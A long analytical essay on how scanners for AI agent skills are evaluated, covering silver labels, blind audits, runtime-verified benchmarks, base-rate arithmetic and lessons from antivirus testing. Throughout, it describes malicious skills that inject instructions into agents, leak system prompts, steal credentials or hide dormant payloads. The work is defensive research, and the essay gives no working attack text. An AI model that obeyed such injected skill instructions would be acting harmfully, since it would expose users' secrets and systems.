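Kappa can show that two scanners disagree, but determining which one is right requires reference labels. ClawHub's verdicts are silver labels, meaning that an automated system produced them without human review. Koc and colleagues acknowledge this and ask other researchers not to treat the verdicts as ground truth. People did check some of the malicious skills in the snapshot, but the first release leaves out the resulting labels.

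Silver labels made it practical to classify 67,453 skills, too many for a team of reviewers to read. ClawHub's system recorded high confidence in 87.1% of its verdicts, though a model can be confident and wrong. Koc and colleagues warn that a different model or moderation policy could move the boundary between clean and suspicious, where most of the close decisions lie.

Silver labels are especially problematic for testing LLM-based scanners because the scanner and the LLM that produced the labels can make the same mistakes. Suppose that SkillSpector's LLM and GPT-5.5, which produced nearly all of ClawHub's verdicts, both tend to mistake a security tutorial that quotes an attack for the attack itself. If SkillSpector flags such a tutorial and GPT-5.5 labels it suspicious, the shared mistake is counted as a correct detection.

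The labels are also circular in a more direct way. ClawHub's verdicts draw on the scanners' outputs, so a SkillSpector flag may help produce the label later used to confirm it. A flag doesn't always lead to a bad verdict, since ClawHub judged 13,633 skills clean despite a SkillSpector flag. It also judged 206 skills malicious, including 50 that no scanner had flagged, based on evidence such as where the skill came from. Still, SkillSpector's flagging of 75.3% of suspicious skills shouldn't be quoted as its detection rate, because its flags may have influenced those verdicts.

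Koc and colleagues study disagreement between scanners instead of agreement with the verdict, partly to avoid circularity. This avoids it for the kappas, which don't use the verdicts. It only partly avoids it for their argument that the scanners specialise in different threats, because that argument relies on breaking down the flags by verdict.

### Human reviewers who could not see the scanners' output

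People can supply labels that don't depend on any scanner. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) audited the three scanners whose results appeared on ClawHub in June 2026: VirusTotal, a static analyser and one that they describe only as LLM-based. The LLM-based scanner may not be SkillSpector, because it flagged a little over a third of the registry, whereas SkillSpector had flagged almost half three weeks earlier.

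To ensure that reviewers read the same files the scanners had judged, Xiong and Zhang kept a skill only if its latest version matched, file for file, a copy in an archive from March. Of the 61,990 skills with a usable result from all three scanners, 276 matched, and at least one scanner had flagged 122 of these. Xiong and Zhang sampled 180 of the matching skills, making sure to include rare combinations of flags, and weighted the results to represent all 276.

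Two annotators, with seven and five years of experience, independently labelled all 180 skills without seeing any scanner output. This precaution is important because a reviewer who knows that VirusTotal has raised an alarm may look for a reason to agree. The annotators then discussed their disagreements and decided to flag 69 skills and leave the other 111 unflagged. The table compares the scanners with those decisions, with 95% intervals in brackets. The false alarm rates are 100% minus the specificity that Xiong and Zhang report.

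| Scanner | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-based | 61.06% (52.86–70.17) | 18.72% (13.29–23.93) | 67.40% (56.14–78.15) |
| Static analysis | 21.67% (16.53–27.27) | 4.62% (1.45–8.03) | 74.84% (57.25–91.94) |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% (19.44–31.08) | 15.46% (12.28–19.05) | 50.74% (38.92–62.55) |

The LLM-based scanner clearly found more malicious skills than any other scanner, but it also raised about four times as many false alarms as static analysis. The intervals for these two scanners' precision overlap too much to rank them on that measure. The reviewers would also have flagged about 37 (24.16%) of the 154 skills that no scanner flagged.

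"Flag" in this audit is much broader than "malicious", so these figures don't show that scanners miss two in five malicious skills, or that a quarter of apparently clean skills are malicious. The annotators flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern about something like privacy, money or data integrity that a person ought to review. Sensitive access alone wasn't enough. This standard is close to ClawHub's "suspicious". The published rates imply that reviewers would have flagged about 107 of the 276 skills, or 39%, and it is very unlikely that so many are attacks.

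The audit provides little evidence about outright malware because its pool contained only skills still on ClawHub in June, which excluded anything the registry had already removed. The pool also excluded every skill that had changed since March, and the intervals don't account for how unusual the remaining skills might be. Xiong and Zhang acknowledge that the labels are fallible and depend on how readily a reviewer escalates a concern. Their paper doesn't report how often the two annotators agreed before they talked.

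Even so, this is better evidence than ClawHub's verdicts on which skills need further review, because the labels don't depend on the scanners being tested.

### Skills that researchers ran to confirm the label

Reviewers who only read a skill have to predict what it would do. Researchers can also run the skill and observe what it does, as Liu and colleagues did to identify their 157 malicious skills.

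The study first searched all 98,380 skills for 14 suspicious patterns, using GPT-5.2 to help find manipulative instructions. It then ran each of the 4,287 skills this flagged for up to 60 seconds in an isolated container with fake access keys planted inside. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, such as sending the fake keys to an outside server. Two researchers reviewed the 762 and confirmed a skill as malicious only if both judged it at least probably malicious. They confirmed 157. Most of the other 605 were harmless, including password managers and tools for authorised security testing.

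People still made the final decision, but they had a record of what the skill did. The two registries removed all 157 skills after reviewing the reports, which gives the labels some outside support. The 99.6% precision figure for the whole process is less informative, because Liu and colleagues measured it on 300 skills and took the 150 malicious ones from the 157 that the same process had already confirmed.

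The 157 confirmed malicious skills are a minimum, and the skills that Liu and colleagues did not confirm are not safe to use as harmless samples. Two researchers read 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and judged that 93.2% contained dormant malware, which needed a trigger that the 60-second run hadn't provided. Another 1.9% were attacks that needed more than one session, and only 4.9% were legitimate security tools. If those shares held for all the unconfirmed candidates, there would be more than 3,900 further malicious skills, about 25 times the number confirmed, and the malicious share of the two registries would rise from 0.16% to roughly 4%.

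That estimate seems surprisingly high. Most of the candidates that did something suspicious when run turned out to be harmless, yet nearly all the unconfirmed candidates were supposedly malware. The estimate also depends on reading code for signs of bad intent, and running the skills was meant to improve on that kind of judgement. The true figure may be well below 4%, but it remains uncertain because "unconfirmed" candidates could be either malicious or harmless.

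### Malicious skills made to order

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) avoided most of the doubt about intent in *MalSkillBench* by having an LLM write malicious skills on purpose. The LLM wrote 3,214 of the benchmark's 3,944 malicious skills. Another 703 are real ones that two researchers checked by hand, and 27 come from the test suites of existing scanners.

A generated skill entered the benchmark only after a test run, in which a coding agent used the skill inside a container that recorded its files, processes and network connections. If the attack was in code, the main check was a simple rule that checked for the expected traces, such as a connection to a particular server. This produces strong labels because the container's records show whether the connection happened.

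Prompt injections often leave no such trace. For these, GPT-5.4-mini read the agent's response and judged whether the injection had affected it. About 40% of the generated skills are prompt injections, so a large part of this "runtime-verified" benchmark depends mainly on an LLM's judgment. Two researchers also examined 300 of the generated skills and agreed with every label, but they could see the verifier's evidence, which makes this a weaker check than the blind reviews in Xiong and Zhang's audit.

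The judge accepted an injection if the agent either obeyed it or recognised and refused it. This is reasonable for labelling, because an instruction to leak a user's secrets is malicious whether or not the agent obeys it. But some of the "verified" attacks therefore never worked. Under AMTSO's baseline rule, a tester would normally leave these out, so a detection rate on *MalSkillBench* does not measure prevented harm.

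The harmless half of the benchmark has weaker labels than the malicious half. It consists of 4,000 of the most downloaded skills on ClawHub, all of which had passed the registry's screening. Popular skills are probably mostly harmless, but these are again silver labels, and they favour any scanner that took part in the screening. VirusTotal flagged only four of the 4,000, probably in part because ClawHub had been using it to block skills since February. VirusTotal's false alarm rate was 15% when measured against Xiong and Zhang's reviewers. The two studies also differ in other ways, including how broadly they define a concern, and a buyer can't learn from either figure how often VirusTotal is wrong in general.

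### Scores that depend on the kinds of harm included

Guo and colleagues tested nine skill scanners, some of them in more than one configuration. The results for four of them show how much the score depends on which malicious skills the tester includes:

| Scanner | Detection rate, all 3,944 malicious skills | Detection rate, 703 real ones | False alarms on 4,000 harmless skills |
|---|---|---|---|
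| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 4 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% | 82 |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% | 620 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with LLM | 92.7% | 98.2% | 1,465 |

VirusTotal looks like one of the worst scanners on the full benchmark but one of the best on real skills. Of the 703 real skills, 609 tried to get malware onto the user's machine, and VirusTotal flagged 99.3% of these. It flagged only 9.1% of the 33 that stole credentials directly. The full benchmark also includes skills that make an agent reveal its system prompt or slip biased content into its answers, which antivirus engines were not designed to find. LLM-based scanners also do poorly on some of these. AI-Infra-Guard flagged 35.8% of the skills that manipulated content, and Cisco's scanner flagged 32.1%.

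Guo and colleagues conclude that testing on real samples alone is misleading, because it favors scanners that happen to suit current attacks. That is a good reason to test on both real and generated samples, but it doesn't make the 21.6% the true figure. They chose the mix of harms in the generated set to cover their categories evenly, not to match how often each harm occurs or how much damage it does. A user worried mainly about malware would learn more from the 87.9%.

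A scanner can also score poorly because a benchmark's labels don't match what the scanner was built to detect. On *MalSkillBench*, Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, which looks for prompt injections and jailbreaks, did worse than random guessing, flagging 26.2% of the malicious skills and 31.4% of the harmless ones. Many malicious skills contain nothing that resembles a jailbreak, while ordinary skills are full of instructions to an AI system. Length may have contributed too, since Guo and colleagues submitted each skill as a single input and the model can process only 512 tokens at a time. Attention Tracker, another prompt injection detector, flagged every skill in the benchmark, including the harmless ones.

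### Error or a division of labour

Koc and colleagues see the disagreement on ClawHub mainly as a division of labour. VirusTotal checks a skill's files for known malware, while SkillSpector checks its instructions for excessive access and poor disclosure, so they flag different skills. On this view, a registry should keep all its scanners and show users the evidence from each, because relying on one would let through whatever that scanner can't detect.

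The best support for this reading comes from *MalSkillBench*, where the labels for malicious skills don't depend on ClawHub's verdicts. VirusTotal caught nearly all the malware delivery but did very poorly on credential theft, which is the pattern specialisation would produce. The LLM-based scanners performed much more evenly across the two categories. On the real samples, Cisco's scanner flagged 72.7% of the skills that stole credentials and every one that delivered malware.

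But scanners that make many unrelated mistakes would also rarely flag the same skills. Xiong and Zhang found at least one disagreement on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three scanners covered, and they argue that low overlap alone isn't evidence that the scanners complement each other. *Context Matters* (2026), a comparison of five scanners on 27,111 skills from the registry Skills.sh, also leans towards scanner error as the explanation. It suggests that scanners misclassify many skills as malicious because they don't consider the repository a skill comes from.

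Xiong and Zhang's published rates allow a rough test of the two readings. In their pool of 276 skills, the LLM-based scanner flagged 97, and the reviewers would have agreed with about 65 of those flags. VirusTotal and static analysis flagged another 25 skills that the LLM-based scanner had passed. If these two scanners were detecting real concerns that the LLM-based scanner can't, most of the 25 should have been real concerns, but the reviewers would have agreed with only four or five. Using all three scanners would have raised the detection rate from 61% to about 65% and added around 20 false alarms.

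This sample is small and unlikely to contain the malware that VirusTotal is best at finding. Still, it suggests that much of the disagreement over which skills deserve a second look is plain error. Guo and colleagues got a similar result when they combined the best scanner in their test, Sentry's, with scanners made for ordinary software packages and with prompt injection detectors. Among the combinations that flagged a skill whenever any tool did, the best had an F1 of 88.5%, compared with 88.6% for Sentry's scanner alone. They attribute this to the added tools not considering whether a skill's actions make sense for its stated purpose.

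Both readings are probably right, but about different harms. VirusTotal seems to add real protection against known malware but little else, and a single "malicious" label can't show this. Koc and colleagues suggest that human reviewers of the disputed skills record several things separately, including each skill's stated purpose, what it actually does, how much access it has and where it sends data. They describe this as a direction for later versions of the dataset but don't commit to it. With separate labels, a tester could score VirusTotal on malware and SkillSpector on excessive access.

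## False alarms when real attacks are rare

Most of the skills and prompts that a scanner checks will be harmless, whatever a tester counts as malicious. A scanner that flags everything, as Attention Tracker did on *MalSkillBench*, has a perfect detection rate, but a registry that used it to block skills would block all the harmless ones too.

Most scanners are more selective than that, but when attacks are rare, even a scanner with a fairly low false alarm rate can raise many more false alarms than true ones. If recent test results carried over to a real registry, some leading skill scanners would raise between six and almost 400 false alarms for each malicious skill they caught.

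### Trading detection against false alarms

Lowering the score at which a scanner flags a skill catches more malicious skills, but also more harmless ones that resemble them.

*SkillScreen* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on 1,500 malicious and 447 harmless skills. The researchers asked GPT-5.5 how likely each skill was to be malicious, and compared its answers with those of a much smaller model, also called SkillScreen, that they had trained for the task.

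| Detection rate | False alarm rate, GPT-5.5 | False alarm rate, SkillScreen |
|---|---|---|
| 72.1% (GPT-5.5's default threshold) | 0.7% | – |
| 95.6% (SkillScreen's default threshold) | 34.7% | 3.3% |
| 99% | 91.1% | 22.6% |

Catching the last few malicious skills adds disproportionately many false alarms. Raising SkillScreen's detection rate from 95.6% to 99% catches about 51 more of the 1,500 malicious skills but also flags about 86 more of the 447 harmless ones.

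GPT-5.5 does so badly at 99% detection partly because it gave few distinct scores. The LLMs that Huang and colleagues prompted for a probability each used only 13 to 60 distinct values, so many skills shared the same score and the threshold could move only in large steps. For every one of these LLMs, the first threshold that reached 99% detection flagged at least 87% of the harmless skills. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that asking each model several times, or reading its internal probabilities, would give finer scores.

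GPT-5.5's detection rate on the same skills could therefore be 72% or 99%, depending on the threshold. Neither number means much without the false alarm rate at that threshold.

### A test on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills

Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, tested their own detection pipeline and three open-source scanners, one of them in two configurations. Two of the scanners were not made for skills. YARA matches files against pattern rules, and Microsoft's OSS-Detect-Backdoor looks for backdoors in software packages. The table adds a row for an imaginary scanner that flags everything.

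| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged, of 80 | Harmless skills flagged, of 60 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' own pipeline | 68 (85%) | 5 (8%) | 0.89 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, default | 73 (91%) | 33 (55%) | 0.79 |
| Flagging everything | 80 (100%) | 60 (100%) | 0.73 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with an LLM | 68 (85%) | 40 (67%) | 0.72 |
| YARA | 73 (91%) | 49 (82%) | 0.72 |
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 (33%) | 17 (28%) | 0.42 |

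Flagging everything gets a better F1 than three of the five real results, because most of the samples are malicious.

Switching on Cisco's LLM analyser made the results worse on both counts. This is weak evidence against LLM analysis in general, since the LLM was Qwen3 8B, a small model that runs locally. The flagging rules also differed, since the default configuration counted any single alert as a flag, while the LLM configuration used the scanner's own verdict of safe or unsafe.

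The pipeline had by far the best balance, but the people who built it also ran the test. They developed it on 560 other skills from the same collections as the test skills, whereas for the other scanners they tuned at most the number of alerts that counted as a flag. The pipeline also used much larger models, including one with 122 billion parameters. Truong-Le and colleagues say that the comparison does not isolate the effect of their design.

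Truong-Le and colleagues' comparison of different versions of the pipeline is more informative, because the same LLM agents gave the verdicts in every version. When the agents were given only each skill's contents, they caught 54 malicious skills and raised 21 false alarms. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.8 try out each skill in a sandbox, skipping anything dangerous and recording what it skipped. When the agents were also given the record of that trial, they caught 63 malicious skills and raised only five false alarms. Adding pattern-matching results increased the number caught to 68 with no more false alarms. Most of the improvement therefore came from trying the skills out, though each skill was tried only once and a second trial might have gone differently.

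One of the five remaining false alarms was a research tool called research-lookup. Its instructions tell the user to download and run the vendor's installation script, and it sends an access key to the service the key belongs to. The sandbox trial gave it a risk score of 27.5, below the pipeline's threshold of 35. The final report described the installation step as benign in one place and as remote code execution in another, then rated the tool malware with a score of 92 out of 100.

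### The same scanners in a real registry

More than half the skills in that test were malicious, but Liu and colleagues confirmed only 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%. At that base rate, 100,000 skills would include about 160 malicious ones and 99,840 harmless ones. The pipeline would catch 85% of the malicious skills, or 136. It would also flag 5 in 60 of the harmless ones, or about 8,300. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, would be 136 / (136 + 8,300), or 1.6%.

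The table repeats this calculation for other published results. Sentry's scanner had the best F1 on *MalSkillBench*, and Guo and colleagues recorded 937 false alarms from it on 4,000 harmless skills.

| Scanner and threshold | True flags per 100,000 skills | False flags per 100,000 skills | Precision in its test | Precision in the registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner, default | 146 | 54,900 | 69% | 0.3% |
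| Sentry's scanner | 157 | 23,400 | 81% | 0.7% |
| SkillScreen at 99% detection | 158 | 22,600 | 94% | 0.7% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues' pipeline | 136 | 8,300 | 93% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.5 at its default threshold | 115 | 700 | 99.7% | 14% |

The scanners are as accurate in the registry as in the tests, but a larger share of their alarms is false there. This is because the registry has 624 harmless skills for every malicious one, whereas Truong-Le and colleagues' test had fewer harmless skills than malicious ones.

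GPT-5.5 at its default threshold has the lowest detection rate in the table and by far the highest precision. It would miss 45 of the 160 malicious skills, compared with two for SkillScreen, but it would raise about 22,000 fewer false alarms. For a registry that blocks flagged skills automatically, that may well be the better deal. (GPT-5.5's false alarm rate comes from only three harmless skills out of 447, however, and its detection rate fell to 43% on skills from other sources.)

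A scanner with an 85% detection rate would have to wrongly flag only about 0.14% of harmless skills, or about one in 730, for even half its flags to be right.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, hides the problem because a scanner that never flagged anything would still be 99.84% accurate in this registry. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) describes the same effect in a public dataset of attacks on an email assistant. Only 0.8% of the attacks in the first phase and 0.3% in the second fully succeeded, so a model that always predicted that the attack would fail would be right more than 99% of the time.

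### How far to trust the registry estimates

The 0.16% base rate is a minimum, because Liu and colleagues could confirm only skills that matched a suspicious pattern and then misbehaved during a short run. Their review of unconfirmed candidates implied a base rate of 4%. At that rate, the pipeline would be much more useful, but still only 30% of its flags would be correct, compared with 6.5% for Cisco's default configuration.

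The base rate also varies between registries and over time. Liu and colleagues studied two registries and found a base rate of 0.08% in one and 0.19% in the other. A single publisher was responsible for 85 of the 157 malicious skills. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers often upload many malicious skills at once. A scanner's precision could therefore rise sharply during an attack campaign and fall afterwards, even if the scanner doesn't change.

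The false alarm rates are just as uncertain. Two-thirds of the harmless skills in Truong-Le and colleagues' collection came from a curated list that nobody had independently checked for security, so a few of the alarms counted as false may have been correct. The rest came from the popular ClawHub skills in *MalSkillBench*. Neither group is a random sample of a registry, and curated and popular skills may set off a scanner more or less often than ordinary ones.

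In *Malicious Or Not*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) ran Cisco's scanner without an LLM on 52,577 skills from Skills.sh, and it flagged 14%. If at most 4% of those skills are malicious, the false alarm rate is between about 10% and 15%, far below the 55% that Truong-Le and colleagues measured. The two teams may have counted flags differently, which could explain much of the gap. With a false alarm rate of 14%, Cisco's scanner would raise about 14,000 false alarms per 100,000 skills instead of 54,900. Its precision would still be only about 1%, even if it kept its 91% detection rate.

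### Zero false alarms in a small test

Suppose a scanner had passed all 60 harmless skills in Truong-Le and colleagues' test. Its vendor might be tempted to advertise zero false alarms. But if a scanner's true false alarm rate is *f*, the chance that it raises no false alarms on *n* independent harmless samples is:

(1 − *f*)^*n*

A scanner with a 5% false alarm rate has about a 4.6% chance (0.95^60) of raising no false alarms on 60 benign samples. A perfect result is therefore still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a false alarm rate of almost 5%. In a registry of 100,000 skills, that rate would produce nearly 5,000 false alarms.

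Zero false alarms in *n* harmless samples rules out false alarm rates above about 3/*n*. A tester would therefore need about 2,200 harmless skills with no false alarms to rule out a rate above 0.14%, the level at which half of the flags would be right.

The pipeline's five false alarms on 60 skills are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 3% to 18%. Even if those skills were perfectly typical, the true number of false flags could therefore be between about 3,000 and 18,000, compared with the estimate of 8,300.

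*MalSkillBench* includes 4,000 harmless skills, enough to measure low false alarm rates. VirusTotal wrongly flagged four of them, a rate that would produce about 100 false alarms in a registry of 100,000 skills. If it also caught malicious skills at the rate it caught the real ones in the benchmark, more than half of its flags would be correct, though ClawHub's earlier screening with VirusTotal probably inflates this figure.

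Antivirus laboratories use far larger collections of clean files. In a 2026 report on one consumer product, AV-TEST lists 1,223,746 of them, with an industry average of two false detections.

### The claim that 46.8% falls to 0.52%

Holzbauer and colleagues collected 238,180 different skills from three marketplaces and GitHub, a site where developers publish code. They report that marketplace scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. When they considered the code repository each flagged skill came from, they found that only 0.52% of the flagged skills remained suspicious. Their paper seems to be another version of *Context Matters*, since both compare five scanners on the same 27,111 skills.

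The 46.8% and 0.52% figures measure different things, so they don't show a fall in the share of malicious skills. The 46.8% is a share of all ClawHub skills. Holzbauer and colleagues describe it as "malicious" in one place and "suspicious" in another, and "suspicious" is probably more accurate. When Koc and colleagues examined ClawHub a few months later, its verdicts were 37.8% suspicious and only 0.3% malicious.

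The 0.52% doesn't include any ClawHub skills, because ClawHub hosts skills itself and there was no repository to examine. Holzbauer and colleagues arrived at it as follows:

1. They took skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own GPT-5.3 analysis had rated as high-risk. Some skills appear in several repositories, which gave 8,153 pairs of a skill and a repository.
2. They drew a random sample of 3,000 pairs and managed to retrieve the repository for 2,887.
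3. An LLM read extracts from each repository, and judged whether the skill fitted the surrounding code and whether the repository itself looked malicious.
4. In 15 pairs, the skill fitted its repository but the repository looked suspicious and was not a security tool.

The 0.52% is 15 out of 2,887 skills that two scanners had already flagged, and it counts suspicious repositories, not malicious skills. It also leaves out most of the 121 pairs (4.2%) where the skill was weakly connected to its repository or the repository looked immature, which could itself be a warning sign.

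A skill can also fit its repository and still be malicious. Liu and colleagues found one that copied a legitimate skill almost exactly but added three lines that secretly uploaded the user's files. The LLM that judged the repositories saw at most 100 lines from each of three code files, so it could easily have missed similar lines.

Holzbauer and colleagues checked their approach by having two researchers review 20 of the repositories. Two repositories were no longer available, and both researchers judged the other 18 benign. By the same calculation as before, this result is compatible with up to 15% of the repositories being malicious.

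Even so, most of the flags were probably false alarms, as the study concludes. Base-rate arithmetic leads to the same conclusion without any information about repositories. But the study doesn't establish that 99.5% of the flagged skills are safe.

Their comparison of five scanners also shows that the number of skills flagged depends heavily on how many scanners have to agree. Of the 27,111 skills that all five scanned, at least one scanner flagged 31%, at least two flagged 9%, and all five flagged 0.12%. Requiring more scanners to agree must reduce false alarms, but without reference labels nobody can tell how many malicious skills it would miss.

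### Harmless prompts that contain suspicious words

A prompt scanner may check every message people send to a model, so false alarms can interrupt ordinary work many times a day. If a company's staff sent 100,000 harmless prompts a day, a 1% false alarm rate would mean 1,000 interruptions.

Prompt scanners can learn to react to words that are common in attacks instead of to the attacks themselves. For example, a scanner might block "Can I ignore this warning light?", an ordinary question about a car, because many prompt injections use the word "ignore". Researchers call this over-defence. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* warns that a detector can score well on a test of attacks and ordinary text while blocking many realistic, harmless prompts that contain such words.

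*InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, a dataset for measuring over-defence. The researchers looked for words that were much more frequent in known prompt injections than in normal requests, and removed those that did not suggest an attack. They then had LLMs write harmless sentences that used the remaining "trigger words" in everyday ways. Of the dataset's 339 sentences, 113 contain one trigger word, 113 contain two and 113 contain three.

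*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) used NotInject to test several recent safety classifiers. IBM's Granite flagged two of the 113 sentences with one trigger word and 12 of those with three, so its false alarm rate rose from 1.8% to 10.6%. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.5%, or four more sentences, and WildGuard's rose from 0.9% to 2.7%, or two more. These two increases are small enough that they could be chance, but Granite's is harder to explain that way.

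ShieldGemma and the LLaDA-Guard model that *Safety Reconstructed* introduced flagged none of the 339 harmless sentences in NotInject. A classifier that never flagged anything would also get a perfect score, so this result is only useful alongside a detection rate for the same model and threshold.

### How antivirus laboratories penalise false alarms

Antivirus laboratories test for false alarms separately and lower a product's rating if it raises too many. This is meant to stop vendors from getting high ratings with products that flag too much. AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) says it is easy to get a high malware detection score by using lax detection rules that cause more false alarms.

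In its Malware Protection Test, AV-Comparatives scans and runs a set of clean files the same way it does the malware. A product can raise up to ten false alarms without a penalty. For products in the best group for protection, 11 to 20 false alarms lower the award by one level, 21 to 40 lower it by two, and more than 40 reduce it to the lowest level.

In March 2026, F-Secure and TotalAV had the best protection of the 20 products, with two compromised machines in 10,000 cases. Both raised 19 false alarms and received the second-highest award. Fortect let through five attacks but raised only ten false alarms and received the highest award. AV-Comparatives also publishes the protection rates on their own for readers who are less worried about false alarms.

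AV-Comparatives does not say how many clean files it used, so readers can't convert its false alarm counts into rates. It notes that no complete collection of legitimate files exists, and says the useful information is which products raise more false alarms than others on the same set.

SE Labs' *Security Evaluation Test Report Home Anti-Malware* (2026) instead combines protection and false alarms into a single score. A product can earn up to 400 points for handling 100 threats and up to 680 for leaving legitimate software and websites alone. Between April and June 2026, Malwarebytes stopped 99 of the threats but lost 52 points for false alarms, and received 94% overall and an AA award. Scanguard stopped 94 with no false alarms, and received 95% and an AAA. Someone who mainly wants protection from malware might reasonably prefer Malwarebytes.

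The two laboratories disagree about how much a program's popularity should matter. SE Labs penalizes products more for blocking popular software, since this affects more people. AV-Comparatives estimates how many people use each program but doesn't base its ratings on these estimates, because a detection rule that wrongly blocks an obscure program today could block a popular one tomorrow. AMTSO's *Guidelines to False Positive* (2018) call it simplistic just to count how many clean files a product flags. AMTSO says that serious false alarms are rare, but that one can do far more damage than a missed piece of malware.

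Popularity probably matters even more for skills. AV-Comparatives expects few false alarms on very widely used files at any given time, because vendors usually put such files on a safe list or fix the mistake quickly. The skill scanners that Holzbauer and colleagues studied don't seem to benefit much from safe lists or quick fixes yet. On Skills.sh, 16% of the skills with more than 1,000 installations had been flagged by at least one scanner, compared with 19% of all skills.

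Vendors often dispute false alarms. According to AV-Comparatives, they argue, for example, that the program was too new, that hardly any customers used it, that nobody had complained, or that other vendors had flagged it too. AV-Comparatives usually rejects these arguments because, if testers accepted them, almost any clean program would count as malware at some point. Vendors of skill scanners will sometimes have a better case. Truong-Le and colleagues counted research-lookup as a false alarm, but they also say that running a script straight from the internet is a real security risk. A scanner that warned about the script without calling the skill malicious would have been right.

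### When flags only put skills in a queue

Low precision matters less if a flag only sends a skill to a human reviewer. A false alarm then takes a few minutes of the reviewer's time, while a missed skill that steals credentials could harm everyone who installs it. Huang and colleagues make this argument for SkillScreen, which they describe as "a triage stage rather than an alarm". They calculate that, at a 99% detection rate, its precision would be 34% if 10% of skills were malicious and 4.5% if 1% were.

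Liu and colleagues' search shows that automated filtering can reduce the number of false alarms people have to review. They confirmed as malicious only 3.7% of the skills that their pattern matching flagged. But automated test runs had ruled out many of the flagged skills before manual review, so the reviewers looked at about five skills for each malicious one they confirmed.

Reviewers can be too scarce to check every alert. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand, mostly from ClawHub, but didn't have time to review everything their detectors had flagged.

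ClawHub's growth gives a rough estimate of how many reviewers a registry would need. It grew from 18,412 skills on 9 March 2026 to 67,453 on 31 May, or by about 590 a day. Suppose a reviewer takes ten minutes per skill and so can check 48 in an eight-hour day. At the pipeline's 8% false alarm rate, about 50 new skills a day would need review, which is enough work for roughly one person. At the 55% rate that Truong-Le and colleagues measured for Cisco's default configuration, about 325 a day would need review, which is enough for seven people. Only about one new skill a day would be malicious at the 0.16% base rate. These figures leave out updates to existing skills, which could add a lot of work.

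So tolerating false alarms seems reasonable for a registry that can afford reviewers, at least with the better scanners. It is much less reasonable for a small company or an individual user, who would have to review the flags themselves.

A second automated scanner could shorten the review queue, but a malicious skill would then reach a reviewer only if both scanners flagged it. Huang and colleagues considered having GPT-5.5 filter SkillScreen's flags. On skills from unfamiliar sources, this would have cut the detection rate to about 43%, because GPT-5.5 missed most of the malicious ones.

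The registry also has to decide whether people can download a flagged skill while it waits for review. If they can, the flag prevents no harm until a reviewer gets to it. If the registry blocks the skill, every false alarm holds up an honest publisher's work, and with one reviewer and 325 flags a day, most of those skills would wait indefinitely.

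## Old, duplicated and unrepresentative test samples

The estimates above assumed that a registry's skills resemble the samples in published tests, but they may not. If the samples are old, vendors may have had time to update their products to detect every one. If the samples include duplicates, one easy attack can count dozens of times. Even new samples without duplicates can differ from what users encounter, for instance because researchers wrote most of the attacks themselves.

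Antivirus testers spent years arguing about old samples. Research on skill scanners has more to say about repeated and unrepresentative ones.

### The WildList and the VB100 award

Early antivirus tests used large collections of viruses, some of which seemed to exist only in those collections. Virus researcher Joe Wells started the WildList, which instead listed viruses that people had reported causing real infections. In *The WildList—Still Useful?* (1999), Vesselin Bontchev agreed that testers should emphasize such viruses more, and noted that most well-known testing bodies were using the list.

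The testing laboratory Virus Bulletin based its VB100 award on the WildList. To earn the award, a product had to detect every WildList sample and raise no false alarms on a set of clean files.

By 2007 the list had fallen well behind. Marx and Dessmann (2007), in *The WildList is Dead, Long Live the WildList!*, set out the problems. They worked for AV-TEST, but their case rested largely on published figures:

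- The list covered only malware that spreads by itself, such as viruses and worms. Panda, an antivirus vendor, had found that 83% of new malware in the first half of 2007 consisted of trojans, which don't.
- AV-TEST was receiving about 225,000 new malicious files a month, while the WildList was gaining about 20 entries. (Many of the files were variants of the same malware, so the real gap was smaller.)
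- The May 2007 list named 84 reporters, of whom 11 had reported anything.
- Each list came out about 40 days after the month it covered. Many tests then used a list that was already three months old, so some samples could be five months old before any product faced them.

Vendors could also get hold of the samples and make sure their products detected everything in the test set. Harley and Lee, who both worked for antivirus vendors, mention this as one of the objections to WildList testing in *Call of the WildList*.

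Virus Bulletin's results show that a perfect score could mean little. In *VB100 April 2009* (Hawes, 2009), the laboratory also scanned a few thousand trojans it had gathered in the previous three months. All five products below received the VB100 award.

| Product | WildList samples detected | Recent trojans detected |
|---|---|---|
| Avira | 100% | 99.08% |
| avast! | 100% | 97.22% |
| AhnLab | 100% | 71.43% |
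| Agnitum | 100% | 69.93% |
| CA Anti-Virus | 100% | 49.91% |

CA Anti-Virus missed half of the recent trojans and got the same award as Avira, which missed fewer than one in a hundred. These results cover only scanning, and Hawes points out that some of the products had firewalls and other defences that the test did not cover.

A year earlier, Hawes (2008) had defended the award against this kind of criticism in *A commitment to quality and reliability*. He wrote that the WildList was never meant to cover all malware and that nothing on it should be new to vendors. The award checked whether a vendor was competent and credible, at a time when more and more fake security software claimed to remove malware. A single pass or failure meant little compared with a steady record of passes.

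This is a reasonable defence of the award, but it means accepting the critics' main point. A test that every competent vendor should pass can expose an incompetent one, but it can't be used to measure how much new malware a product will stop.

### Frozen products and fresh samples

Marx and Dessmann suggested testing products with archived updates. A tester would take a product as it stood at the end of May, before the vendor could have seen the official list, and measure how much of May's malware it detected.

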